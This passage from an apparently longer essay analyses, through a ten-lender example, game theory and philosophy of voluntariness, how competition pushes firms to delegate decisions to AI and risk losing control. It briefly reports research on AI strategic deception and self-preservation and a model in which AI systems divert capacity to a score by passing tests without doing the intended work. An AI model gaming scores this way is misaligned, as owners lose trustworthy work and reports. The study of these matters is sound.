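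On the narrow view, competition is still dangerous because it can lead to loss of control. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to lead people to give AI more important roles and wider permissions. Eventually society could reach a "state of vulnerability", in which a misaligned system or an ordinary malfunction would be enough to cause a loss of control. The ten lenders may have brought their country closer to that state. If all ten systems had the same hidden flaw, for instance, the country could be left without working lenders or anyone trained to do their work.

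A narrow definition should also make the risk easier to measure, though the evidence so far is weak. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", largely because experiments in artificial settings may not carry over to real use. This rating describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control. They considered only systems from mid-2025 or earlier and excluded passive and delegated loss of control, which they list as a limitation.

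The case for a wide definition starts from the fact that machines can cause harm as a group even when none of them malfunctions. Barrett and colleagues use a safety engineering method that treats accidents as failures of control in a whole system of people and machines. They point out that every AI in such a system may operate exactly as trained and still create a hazard. This describes the lenders well, but the detailed analysis covers only a simple arrangement with one controller. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully addressed systems with no single controller, such as the lending market.

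Definitions also influence what people study. If regulators ask only for tests of active loss, companies will produce evidence only about active loss. Gradual loss through delegation may then look safe because nobody has examined it, and by the time the harm is obvious, the loan officers who could have taken the work back may have retired.

A wide definition of loss of control can cover almost any dependence on technology. Few shops could go back to paper accounts without losing business, but it would be odd to say that humanity has lost control of bookkeeping. The cost of going back helps to define loss of control, but it doesn't exclude this case, because returning to paper would be expensive too. It also matters whether people have lost the power to change something they have good reason to want to change.

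A single definition probably cannot serve every purpose. A narrow one suits an AI developer's duties, because the developer can test and correct its own models. A financial regulator or the writer of a national risk report needs a wider one, because they have to notice what happens across all ten lenders. A conclusion reached under one definition therefore shouldn't be assumed to hold under the other. If the lenders fall outside the EU Code's definition, their supplier has no duty under that heading to prevent what happened, but the country may still have lost control of its lending.

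## What kind of competition drives the delegation

Whether competition makes the lenders' delegation a collective-action failure depends on what a lender gains by delegating, what its decision costs the other nine, and whether its gain changes with what they do. With small changes in these amounts, the same ten decisions can be a trap, a misunderstanding or a sensible investment.

### The ten lenders in numbers

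Suppose each lender earns 10 million a year while all ten keep their loan officers. Delegating saves a lender 4 million, but every delegation costs each of the ten lenders 1 million, including the one that delegated. So when *k* lenders have delegated, a lender that still has loan officers earns 10 − *k* million and one that has delegated earns 14 − *k* million.

Part of the shared harm is lower interest rates, because lenders with cheaper operations compete harder for borrowers. The rest is the loss of things all lenders used, such as a pool of trained officers to hire from and human decisions to compare their own with.

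If the other nine lenders keep their officers, a lender earns 10 million by doing the same and 13 million by delegating. If the other nine have delegated, it earns 1 million by keeping its officers and 4 million by delegating. Delegating adds 3 million whatever the others do, so all ten delegate and earn 4 million each instead of 10 million. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each delegation brings the delegating lender 4 million but costs all ten lenders, including that one, 1 million each. Their combined earnings therefore fall by 6 million with each delegation, from 100 million when none has delegated to 40 million when all have.

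On these payoffs, a lender earned more by delegating whether or not its rivals delegated, although their decisions affected how much it earned. This undermines each lender's excuse that its rivals were delegating too, because it would have delegated even if it had been certain that they would not.

The lenders' loss is also not necessarily the country's loss. If all of the missing 60 million went to borrowers as lower rates, the lenders would be like a price-fixing cartel that had collapsed, and most people would be glad. The country is worse off only if it loses something that nobody else gains, such as the ability to tell a mistaken loan refusal from a sound one, and if that is worth more than the savings.

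### Two variants

Now suppose that borrowers like loan officers enough to punish the first lender that removes them. When *m* other lenders delegate, a lender earns 10 − 1.5*m* million if it keeps its officers and 7 − 0.5*m* million if it delegates. If no others delegate, keeping the officers earns 3 million more. If three others delegate, both choices earn 5.5 million, and delegating earns more only when more than three do. If all nine others delegate, a lender loses 3.5 million by keeping its officers and earns 2.5 million by delegating.

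This is an *assurance game*. It has two stable outcomes, one where every lender delegates and one where none does, because no lender wants to be the only one to delegate or the only one to refuse. Here the lenders' excuse may be true, and trust might be enough to prevent the bad outcome. If six lenders were certain to keep their officers, none of the other four could gain by delegating. But a rumour could be enough to cause the bad outcome. If a software seller convinced every lender that four of its rivals had already signed, all ten would soon sign.

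In the other variant, each delegation costs every lender only 0.2 million, and the other payoffs are the same as in the original case. All ten still delegate, but each ends up with 12 million instead of 10, so none of them would want an agreement to stop, and there is no collective-action failure among them. But the shopkeeper still cannot get his loan, and the country may still have lost collective control of its lending. A loss of control can therefore happen without a failure to cooperate, at least among those who delegate.

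| Case | Keeps officers while *m* others delegate | Delegates while *m* others do | All ten keep | All ten delegate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 10 − *m* | 13 − *m* | 10 | 4 |
| Assurance game | 10 − 1.5*m* | 7 − 0.5*m* | 10 | 2.5 |
| Small shared cost | 10 − 0.2*m* | 13.8 − 0.2*m* | 10 | 12 |

If delegating saves a lender 4 million and there are ten lenders, the dilemma arises when each delegation costs every lender between 0.4 and 4 million. Below that range, the savings outweigh the combined damage, and above it, a lender's own share of the damage is enough to stop it delegating. Nobody will know the real figure precisely, and an estimate wrong by a factor of three could change whether the lenders face a dilemma.

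### Telling the cases apart

An outside observer sees ten lenders without loan officers in all three cases, but the history of adoption can help tell them apart. If the first lender to delegate prospered while its rivals still had officers, the assurance game is unlikely. If adoption stayed low for years and then spread quickly, there may have been a threshold, though a sudden fall in the price of the software would produce the same pattern. Lenders that ask the legislature for rules that bind every lender probably believe they are in one of the two bad cases, but established firms sometimes ask for rules to keep out newcomers.

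Real cases can also mix the structures. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) begins with a magazine report on why professional ice hockey players did not wear helmets, even after one of them suffered a serious head injury. Some thought a helmet would make them play worse, which is a reason to go without one regardless of what the others do. Others feared ridicule, which would fade as more players wore one. One player admitted that going without was foolish but said he didn't wear a helmet "because the other guys don't". He added that nobody would mind if the league required helmets. According to a column in the Taipei Times (2005), players almost always favoured such a rule when they voted in secret.

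The comparison fits the lenders because a rule for everyone would give most of them what they want. But it doesn't capture how going without a rule affects them, because a player who has played without a helmet for ten years can put one on tomorrow, and the league is still as able to require helmets as it was before.

Schelling also asked how many people must restrain themselves to end up better off than if nobody did, even when everyone else carries on. In the original ten-lender case the answer is five. If five lenders keep their officers and five delegate, those who keep their officers earn 5 each, compared with 4 if all ten delegated. Those who delegate earn 9 each, and any one of the first five could earn 8 by delegating while the other four did not. The five might still keep their officers if each understood that one departure would end the arrangement and leave everybody with 4.

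### The commons that the lenders use up

*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) describes a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal receives nearly all the proceeds from its sale, while the damage from overgrazing falls on everyone. He therefore adds another, and the other herdsmen do the same until the pasture is ruined. The lender in the original case faces the same kind of calculation, since it receives all of a 4 million saving and bears a tenth of the 10 million damage. Hardin's other example, pollution, is closer in one respect, because factory waste can harm people who, like the shopkeeper, never shared in the profits.

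The lenders use up a resource, the capacity to question and change lending decisions. It included officers who could recognise a mistaken refusal, managers who had once done the job, and applicants who knew what to ask. All ten lenders drew on it. An officer trained by one could move to another, and a regulator could check one lender's refusals against the others' decisions.

This makes the lenders' commons harder to manage than a pasture. Herdsmen who have ruined their grass can still count the cattle and see who owns them, so they know what to limit. Lenders or legislators can't agree on which refusals need a human review unless someone can tell good refusals from bad ones, and delegation removes the people who do that. As the resource shrinks, people also lose some of the knowledge they need to coordinate, though courts, regulators, journalists and universities have some of it too.

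It also suggests that the payoffs above change too regularly as more lenders delegate. The first few delegations might barely harm the other lenders, since they could hire the officers who had lost their jobs. The ninth or tenth might do much more harm by closing the last place where people learned the work.

Hardin thought an open commons ended in ruin, and that the remedy was private property or "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that many communities had done better without selling the resource or handing it to the state. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred anyone from sending more cows to the shared alpine pasture than he could feed through the winter. Fishers in Alanya, in Turkey, drew lots for fishing spots and moved one spot along each day, so everyone had a turn at the best ones.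 Ostrom also described failures, including two other Turkish fisheries. In an encyclopedia entry published by Econlib, Hardin later limited his claim to an "unmanaged commons".

Experiments support this. In *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner had groups of eight people draw on a shared resource for money. Groups that could talk did much better, even when nothing enforced their promises. So we can't conclude from the prisoner's dilemma that people will break a promise just because each of them would gain by it.

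The lenders meet several of the conditions that Ostrom found in lasting arrangements. They are few, everyone knows who they are, and they expect to deal with one another for years. Monitoring would be harder than in Törbel, where villagers could count cows. A lender could keep a loan officer who approved whatever the software recommended, and its rivals would have trouble proving it. Ostrom's herders and fishers also depended on the resource for their living, while the lenders can manage without theirs, and much of the harm falls on applicants who have no part in any agreement.

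Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) helps explain why those applicants may not organise. Olson argued that large groups usually fail to pursue a common interest unless someone forces members to contribute or rewards those who do, because each member can enjoy the result without helping. Small groups have better chances. In the original case, a law requiring every lender to keep its loan officers would be worth 6 million a year to each lender. A single lender would gain by funding a 5 million campaign for it, and four would gain by splitting the cost of a 20 million one. The borrowers may have more at stake in total, but there are millions of them, so each has little reason to contribute. Olson's argument also assumes that people know what their interest is, and a refused applicant who has never dealt with a loan officer may not know that one would have approved the loan.

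### Races to the bottom

In a *race to the bottom*, each party lowers a standard because the others have lowered theirs. The American lawyer William Cary used a similar phrase in 1974 for states that, in his view, loosened their company law to attract businesses from one another. The lenders would fit this description if they had cut human review in stages, each time in response to a rival, for example from an hour per application to ten minutes and then to a glance.

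The assurance game contains such a race, but the original payoffs do not. In the assurance game, a lender that delegates loses 3 million if no rival has delegated and gains 6 million if all nine have, so each delegation raises the payoff from delegating for the remaining lenders. Under the original payoffs, the gain is 3 million however many rivals have delegated.

Competition can also raise standards. The political scientist David Vogel showed in *Trading Up* (1995) that California's strict limits on car emissions spread elsewhere, partly because manufacturers wanted to keep selling in a large market. Customers or a large buyer can have a similar effect in lending if they insist on human review and can check that it happens. Most borrowers could check the interest rate more easily than they could check whether a person had reviewed their application.

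### Formal models of AI races

Most mathematical work on competition over AI concerns the companies and states that build it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s*, and otherwise there is a disaster.

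A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, the team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

The simplest version assumes that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to a rival, so its expected gain is *se*ε/μ. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster, so its expected loss is ε/*n*. The gain equals the loss at *s* = μ/(*en*), and teams choose complete safety if that figure is 1 or more. More teams and more enmity therefore reduce safety. Safety rises with μ, because lowering safety helps a team less when capabilities differ widely.

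Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams know more. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and μ is 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge about capability makes the race more dangerous because some teams learn that they need to gamble. A team that knows it is weak cuts its safety precautions to compensate. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts precautions if the runner-up is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues find that the race is always safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Whether private or public knowledge is more dangerous depends on the enmity between teams and on μ, which measures how much capability matters relative to risk-taking.

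In another exception, adding teams makes a disaster less likely when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. With μ at 10 and enmity still 1, the risk falls from about 1.3% with two teams to about 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this version, and with more teams, the winner is less likely to be weak.

The race is a collective-action failure for the teams themselves. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for each team's expected payoff. When enmity is 1, this payoff is the expected level of safety divided by the number of teams. Two fully informed teams in the example above would each expect a payoff of about 0.29, compared with 0.5 if both were completely safe.

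If "safety" means the human review a firm keeps, part of the model applies to delegation, since firms give up something valuable to get ahead. The rest fits the lenders poorly because they share a market instead of racing for a single prize, and their software does what they ask.

Later models let the competitors choose repeatedly. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams decide in each round whether to follow safety precautions, and they share the market's benefits in proportion to their speed. A team that skips precautions may be caught and lose that round's income. Private and common interests conflict only for some combinations of risk and race length. In other conditions, skipping precautions is better for everyone, as with the ten lenders when their shared cost is small.

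*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested such a game on people. Anonymous pairs played rival companies that chose safe or unsafe development in each round, and falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe development. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) gave a similar game to advanced language models and found their strategies more extreme than people's. In that game, a safe round moves a company forward by 1 step at a cost, while an unsafe round moves it by 1.5 steps and adds to its risk of a setback. Each company bears the risk it takes, so the game has no commons. The result from human players still matters for delegation because it suggests that the last lenders to decide may feel more pressure than a fixed gain of 3 million would imply.

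Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do. In their model, splitting the same resources among more firms leads the firms to put more into speed and raises the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect that reaching AGI would leave them worse off. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, they find no case in which dividing resources among more firms makes the outcome safer, but they assume a fixed pool of resources.

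Some writers deny that the race between states is a dilemma. *Against Racing to AGI* argues that racing is in nobody's self-interest, because cooperation offers most of the same benefits with much less risk. If so, a state that races has misjudged its own payoffs, and better information might be enough to stop it. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of catastrophe. People who disagree about the danger may also disagree about which game the states are playing.

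These models explain little about how the habit of handing decisions to AI spreads between organisations. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the questions researchers still need to study.

### Markets that automate too much

The closest formal match to the ten lenders comes from the economics of layoffs. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) starts from the fact that workers are also customers. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps the whole saving, but the worker's lost spending hurts every firm in the market. Here *s* is the saving per task rather than a level of safety, ℓ is the lost spending, and *N* is the number of firms. A firm gains by automating whenever *s* is greater than ℓ/*N*, but firms as a group lose whenever *s* is less than ℓ. In the simplest version, where every task is equally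 easy to automate, a saving of 4 and a loss of 10 reproduce the original ten-lender payoffs exactly.

The number of firms also matters in this model. If there were two lenders and each delegation still did 10 million of damage in total, each lender would bear 5 million of it, and neither would delegate to save 4 million. With three lenders, each would bear about 3.3 million, and all three would delegate. A monopolist would bear the full cost, so it would never automate more than suited it. But a country that merged its lenders for this reason would give one firm control over who gets credit.

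If some tasks are harder to automate than others, firms automate only part of their work, but still more than would maximise their combined profit. In one illustration they automate twice that much. The excess disappears if displaced workers recover all their lost income. If those workers move to better-paid jobs, firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think firms in most economies automate too much, because displaced workers have usually suffered lasting losses of earnings.

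They distinguish their result from a coordination failure that firms could solve by talking. They argue that automating is profitable whatever the other firms do, so no firm has a reason to keep a promise not to automate. This follows from the payoffs and the assumption that firms choose only once. It is less certain for ten lenders that meet every year, because Ostrom and her colleagues found that people cooperated more when they could talk.

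Their explanation also fits lending poorly. Loan officers make up a tiny share of any country's borrowers, so lenders would hardly notice losing them as customers. The arithmetic applies to lenders only if some other shared loss, such as the loss of trained judgement, is large enough.

Competition can restrain AI systems as well as spread their use. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, November 2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper, considers many small firms whose AI systems pursue both the firm's profit and a score its owners don't care about, for example by passing a test without doing the intended work. The owners cannot enforce how a system uses its computing capacity. As the systems divert more capacity to the score, a loss across the whole economy becomes more likely.

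Falling wages discourage this diversion. When systems do less useful work, firms want fewer workers and wages fall, which makes the remaining useful work more profitable and gives each system a reason to return to it. The risk of a common loss weakens this effect because it threatens profits more than it threatens the score. For some values, the model has two stable outcomes, much as the assurance game does. The systems divert about 3% of capacity in one and about 87% in the other.

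Pinter also finds that firms in a one-sector economy install too much AI, because each ignores what its investment adds to wages and the common risk. In a numerical example, they install 1 unit of capacity when about 0.86 would be best for people. With two sectors, the result can reverse, and more AI in one of them can make people better off. Pinter asked four language models for plausible values, and their central estimates implied that systems would divert between 1% and 7% of capacity, with little amplification from common risk. He calls this exercise exploratory, and the models' answers can't replace measurements.

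In this model, private and social interests diverge only if owners cannot stop their systems from diverting capacity. The model therefore cannot explain the ten lenders, whose systems pursue only the targets they are given. The general point about market discipline still applies to the lenders, because market discipline corrects only mistakes that show up in a firm's accounts, and wrongful refusals don't show up there.

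If nine lenders delegate to AI and refuse every shopkeeper with an irregular income, a tenth that employs loan officers could make money by picking out the reliable ones. Delegating would then become less attractive as more lenders did it, and the market might keep some loan officers without any agreement among lenders. That requires enough reliable shopkeepers to cover the officers' salaries, and a tenth lender that survives until they come to it.

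## Whether delegation under competitive pressure is voluntary

Managers who delegate to keep up with rivals often say they had no choice, and several writers on AI agree. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) expects companies, political parties and armies to hand AI systems a growing share of their decisions, even if they would rather not, because they "cannot afford not to". He already sees a mild version of this among students who use AI because their classmates do, and artists who use it to avoid being undercut. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that firms which refuse to let AI guide their decisions will fall behind, until replacing human managers seems inevitable. It makes a stronger claim about armies, arguing that governments will in effect be forced to rely on automated defences because a force without them would be outmatched.

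Whether this is right affects the choice between the two descriptions. It sounds natural to say that the lenders lost something if they were forced to delegate, but if they chose to, it sounds more as though they gave it away.

"Cannot afford" covers two different situations, as the payoffs in the previous section show. Suppose nine lenders have delegated and the tenth is deciding. In the original case, if the tenth refuses, it makes a profit of 1 million a year instead of 4 million. In the assurance game, it loses 3.5 million a year and eventually closes, unless its owners are willing to cover the losses indefinitely.

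### Cargo in a storm

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle discusses sailors who throw their cargo overboard to save a ship in a storm. Nobody throws goods away for the sake of it, but any sensible person would do it to save the crew. He calls such actions mixed but thinks they are more like voluntary actions, because at that moment they are worth choosing and the person has the power to do them or not. An action is forced without qualification only when its cause is outside the person and the person contributes nothing, as when the wind carries someone off.

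By this standard, both lenders acted voluntarily. The one facing closure resembles the sailors, and Aristotle would probably sympathise with it. He thinks people deserve forgiveness when they do wrong under pressure nobody could endure, although he considers some acts so bad that one should die rather than commit them. The lender facing a lower profit has a weaker case. Aristotle considers it ridiculous to say that pleasant things force us to pursue them, since everything anyone does would then be forced. A board that says the savings compelled it to delegate is making much the same claim.

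The comparison fails in one respect. The sailors did not cause the storm, but the pressure on each lender came from other lenders delegating. Each of the ten, by delegating to save itself, made conditions worse for the rest.

### Rivals within their rights

The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that whether a person's choice is voluntary depends on who or what narrowed their options. The choice is still voluntary if nature narrowed them, or if other people did, as long as those people acted within their rights.

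Nozick imagines 26 women and 26 men who all want to marry, and who agree on how desirable each member of the other sex is. The most desirable two marry each other, then the next two, and so on, until the last woman and the last man must marry each other or stay single. Each would have preferred any of the other 25, but Nozick holds that they marry voluntarily, because nobody wronged them by marrying someone else. He argues that a worker who must take a job or starve likewise chooses voluntarily, if everyone whose decisions produced that situation acted voluntarily and within their rights.

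On this view, if the nine other lenders were entitled to buy the software, the tenth delegated voluntarily even if it would otherwise have gone bankrupt. But if some of them undercut it by illegally refusing to explain decisions to applicants, its choice might not have been voluntary, even though its finances would be the same.

This makes Nozick's test hard to use here. People disagree about whether a lender may delegate without regard to the effect on everyone else, and they would have to settle that before they could say whether the tenth lender was forced. G. A. Cohen raised a more general objection in *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983). If rightful acts cannot force anyone, then a justly convicted prisoner is not forced to be in prison, which is hard to believe.

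### No acceptable alternative

Serena Olsaretti rejects Nozick's test in *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004). She argues that a choice is non-voluntary if someone makes it because they have no acceptable alternative, judged by an objective standard such as well-being. She uses two examples to distinguish voluntariness from freedom. Daisy is free to leave her city because nobody would stop her, but she stays non-voluntarily because she would die crossing the surrounding desert. Wendy is not free to leave hers because it has a fence that nobody can cross, but she stays voluntarily because she likes it there and would stay even without the fence.

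In *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*, the economist Anthony de Jasay objects that on Olsaretti's account people can be forced without anyone forcing them. Olsaretti intends this result. On her view, a robbery victim's choice is non-voluntary because the victim has no acceptable alternative, and a worker who faces destitution has none either. Anyone who claims that the market forced the lenders needs an account of this kind, since no rival threatened them.

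Colburn (2008), in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, develops Olsaretti's definition in ways that make the lenders' excuse harder to defend. He argues that an alternative is unacceptable only if it would cause serious harm, more than a person could reasonably be expected to bear. It must also be bad in itself, not just much worse than another option. A profit of 1 million doesn't become unacceptable because 4 million was available, so a lender that delegated to avoid a lower profit did so voluntarily.

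The lender facing closure has a better claim to be delegating non-voluntarily, but that claim depends on whom closure would harm. A company has no well-being of its own. Its shareholders may own many other shares, its directors may find other work, and delegating would itself put most of its loan officers out of work. Colburn does count harm to people whose well-being the decision-maker treats as her own. So a family that would lose its home along with its small lending business might delegate non-voluntarily, but a large bank with the same percentage loss probably would not.

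Colburn also considers motive, and would call a choice non-voluntary only if the person made it *solely* because the alternatives were so harmful. On his view, a lender that would have closed without the software still delegated voluntarily if it also wanted the software to lower its salary bill, or if it never noticed it was close to ruin.

A mistaken belief can also make a choice non-voluntary. In one of Colburn's examples, a bank manager opens the safe for a robber whose gun, unknown to her, is empty. She acts non-voluntarily because she believes she will die if she refuses. Similarly, if a software seller falsely told a small family lender that all nine of its rivals had signed, the lender's decision could be non-voluntary even though none of them had. Colburn adds that the manager might be to blame for not finding out the facts earlier, but that this is a separate judgement. A lender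 that never checked the seller's story might deserve the same criticism.

The timing of the threat matters too. In the assurance game, a lender that keeps its officers still makes a profit until seven rivals have delegated. If the ten decided one after another, only the last three would have lost money that year by refusing. The earlier ones might reply that they could foresee later losses. Colburn discusses a similar case, in which a heavy drinker gives up because drinking will eventually kill him. He thinks the decision is voluntary, because one more drink probably wouldn't kill him. By that reasoning, a lender that delegates this year to avoid closing in five years has acted voluntarily, and so has one that hands over its decisions a few at a time, if no single step is necessary for its survival.

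States may have a stronger claim than firms that they are forced to delegate, because defeat in war could kill their citizens. A defence minister might also think it morally wrong to leave soldiers outmatched. Colburn would say that this moral reason does not make the choice non-voluntary, since someone who rescues a drowning child because it would be wrong to let the child die still acts voluntarily. Olsaretti, in *The Concept of Voluntariness – A Reply*, accepts his point about beliefs but thinks the moral character of the options can affect whether a choice is voluntary. They could therefore disagree about whether a minister who faced no personal danger and delegated only from duty did so voluntarily.

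### Free separately, unfree together

Cohen asked whether workers under capitalism are forced to sell their labour. He imagined ten people in a locked room with one key. Any of them could use it to leave, but the door would then lock for good behind that person. Since nobody tries, each is free to leave as long as none of the others does, but they are not free to leave together. Cohen called this *collective unfreedom*.

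He thought many workers were in this position. Some poor immigrants to Britain had saved enough to open shops, so other workers could probably have done the same, but there was not room for all of them to do it. Ehring (2020), in *Are Workers Forced to Work?*, describes the claim that workers are forced to sell their labour as ambiguous, because it can be false of them individually but true of them collectively.

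The ten lenders are in almost the reverse position from the people in Cohen's room, where one person can leave but the ten cannot all leave. A lender that brings back its officers alone loses 3 million a year, but if all ten brought them back together, each would gain 6 million. If the lenders can agree on a rule and enforce it, they are collectively free to bring back their officers, even though none of them can afford to do so alone.

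Cohen's room is a better model of the niche market described at the end of the previous section. Suppose there are enough reliable shopkeepers with irregular incomes to support one lender with loan officers, but not two. Any one of the ten lenders could have kept its officers and made a living, but only if the other nine did not keep theirs. So evidence that one firm prospered without delegating doesn't show that its whole industry could have done the same.

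Cohen's view of when an individual is forced is close to Olsaretti's, since he also asks whether the person had a reasonable alternative. The table compares the four accounts.

| Account | Refusing means a lower profit | Refusing means closure |
|---|---|---|
| Aristotle | Voluntary | Mixed, but closer to voluntary |
| Nozick | Voluntary if rivals acted within their rights | The same |
| Olsaretti, as Colburn develops her view | Voluntary | Non-voluntary only if closure would seriously harm someone who matters to the decision-maker, and that was the sole reason |
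| Cohen | Not forced individually | Forced individually if closure is not a reasonable alternative |

Nobody on this list gives the lender facing lower profit much of an excuse, unless its rivals broke the rules. This matters because lower profit is probably a more common threat than failure. Most claims that a firm "had to" adopt AI include no evidence that it would otherwise have failed.

### What organisations say about their motives

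In surveys, many executives say they feel pressure from rivals. IBM's *2025 CEO Study*, which covered 2,000 chief executives in 33 countries, found that 64% invested in some technologies before they clearly understood the value, because they feared falling behind. Respondents also reported that only a quarter of their AI projects in recent years had produced the expected return. IBM sells AI services, so it has an interest in publicising such fears, and the question about falling behind was not limited to AI.

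The pressure can also come from a firm's own board. In a 2025 Harris Poll for the software company Dataiku, 74% of more than 500 chief executives said they could lose their jobs within two years if they failed to show measurable gains from AI. Such an executive has a personal reason to adopt AI even if the firm would do fine without it.

When a firm requires its staff to use AI, delegation can be more voluntary for the firm than for the staff. In April 2025, Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told employees that using AI was a basic expectation, and that teams wanting more people must first show why AI could not do the work. He warned that standing still was slow failure. Shopify was growing quickly at the time, so it was not choosing between AI and closure, and it had more room to refuse AI than an employee who disliked the policy.

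Firms with disappointing results from AI may have adopted it because they expected later gains, rather than out of fear. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI, and more than 80% of firms reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives still expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. An executive who adopts AI because of that expectation is making a voluntary investment, though perhaps an unwise one.

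None of these figures measures delegation in the sense used here, because a firm can use AI everywhere and still have people make its decisions. When the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed about 120 British financial firms in 2024, three-quarters used AI, but only 2% of the uses they reported involved fully autonomous decisions.

Even an honest executive may be unable to separate competitive pressure from the benefits of delegating, because one of those benefits is avoiding a loss to rivals. An interviewer would therefore learn little by asking "Did competitors influence your decision?" They would learn more by asking whether the firm would have delegated if no rival had, and whether it would support an enforceable rule against delegation that bound everyone.

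| | Would support a rule for everyone | Would oppose a rule for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Would delegate even if no rival did | Original case | Small shared cost |
| Would delegate only if rivals did | Assurance game | Delegation works better when others delegate too |

Only the firms in the bottom row delegate because others do. Firms in the top left regret the overall result but would have delegated even if others had not. The bottom right might include a lender that adopts the software so that its systems can exchange data with everyone else's.

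What firms do is better evidence of why they delegate than managers' answers to hypothetical questions, which commit them to nothing and which they have reasons to shade. Managers may blame competitive pressure after a project fails but emphasize expected benefits when talking to investors. If monopolies and public agencies delegated as quickly as firms with many rivals, competition could not be the main reason, though they might still be copying one another. A firm that lobbied for a binding rule that would force it to give up profitable software would be more believable than one that only reported feeling pressure in a survey.

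### Giving control away freely

Even if all ten lenders had delegated voluntarily, it would not follow that anyone still controlled lending, because people can freely give control away. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that the law should not enforce a person's sale of himself into slavery, because the principle of freedom cannot require that someone be "free not to be free". Mill usually opposed interfering with choices that mainly affect the person who makes them, because he valued people's liberty to choose, but this sale would end that liberty in a single act.

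A person who sells himself into slavery can't later change his mind. Mill saw that this objection applied well beyond slavery, and he discussed Wilhelm von Humboldt's proposal that agreements for personal services should bind people only for a limited time. A similar rule could make delegation to AI expire unless a board renewed it, although the board would have little choice but to renew if the lender no longer had anyone who could do the work.

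The comparison with Mill's slave is limited in two ways. Law and force hold a slave, whereas each lender can cancel its software contract and is held only by what cancelling would cost. And Mill's slave gives up his own freedom, while the lenders' decisions also reduce what refused applicants and the rest of the public can do about lending, and the boards cannot consent for them.

A lender could also delegate involuntarily and keep control. This would happen if a regulator ordered it to use the software but let it return to loan officers at a month's notice, and the lender kept enough officers to do so. Aristotle's sailors, under pressure from a storm, threw their cargo overboard but could still steer the ship.

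### Delegating, ceding and losing

Aguirre writes that competitors will "delegate or cede" control, and that present examples feel like "pressured delegation, but not control loss". These words are worth separating:

- Someone who *delegates* hands over a decision. If the power to take it back remains, so does control.
- Someone who *cedes* control knowingly gives up the power to take the decision back.
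- Someone who *loses* control ends up without that power and never decided to give it up.

People can easily go from delegating control to losing it without noticing. Aguirre imagines a chief executive whose AI adviser is right so often that the executive ends up just clicking "yes". The executive can still click "no", but may no longer know when to. Aguirre expects such delegation to end with systems that people can't turn off, just as they can't turn off the internet or capitalism.

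A decision can therefore be voluntary when a lender makes it and hard to undo a few years later. In the first year, a lender might rehire its officers within weeks. By the fifth, the officers have other careers and customers expect an answer in minutes, so returning to human officers could put the lender out of business. Olsaretti could say that the lender delegated voluntarily but continues non-voluntarily. Aristotle would still hold the lender responsible because it made the original choice. He compares people who can no longer change their character to someone who has thrown a stone and cannot call it back, although he could have chosen not to throw it.

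Official usage often ignores the difference between ceding control and losing it. The *Singapore Consensus*, for example, counts passively ceding control as a form of loss. That makes sense when assessing danger, because humans are no longer in control either way. The difference matters more when judging whether the people concerned agreed to the result and how far competitive necessity excuses ceding control.

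In the ten lenders' case, each board delegated its own lending decisions and may later lose the practical ability to take them back. The boards could not give up the country's control over lending, because they never held it. The legislature could have given it up by debating whether the country should still be able to change how lenders grant credit and deciding that it need not. If the legislature never discussed the matter, and later found that no rule it could pass would bring human judgement back, the country would have lost control through ten decisions that may each have been voluntary.

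## Whether people acting together could still reverse it

If a country could still return to human lending decisions by passing a law or reaching an agreement, but does not, its people are failing to act together. They have lost collective control if nothing they could do together would bring those decisions back. This is the best test for choosing between the two descriptions of the ten lenders, but it is hard to apply because an option that nobody uses looks much the same from outside as one that no longer exists.

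### What a group is able to do

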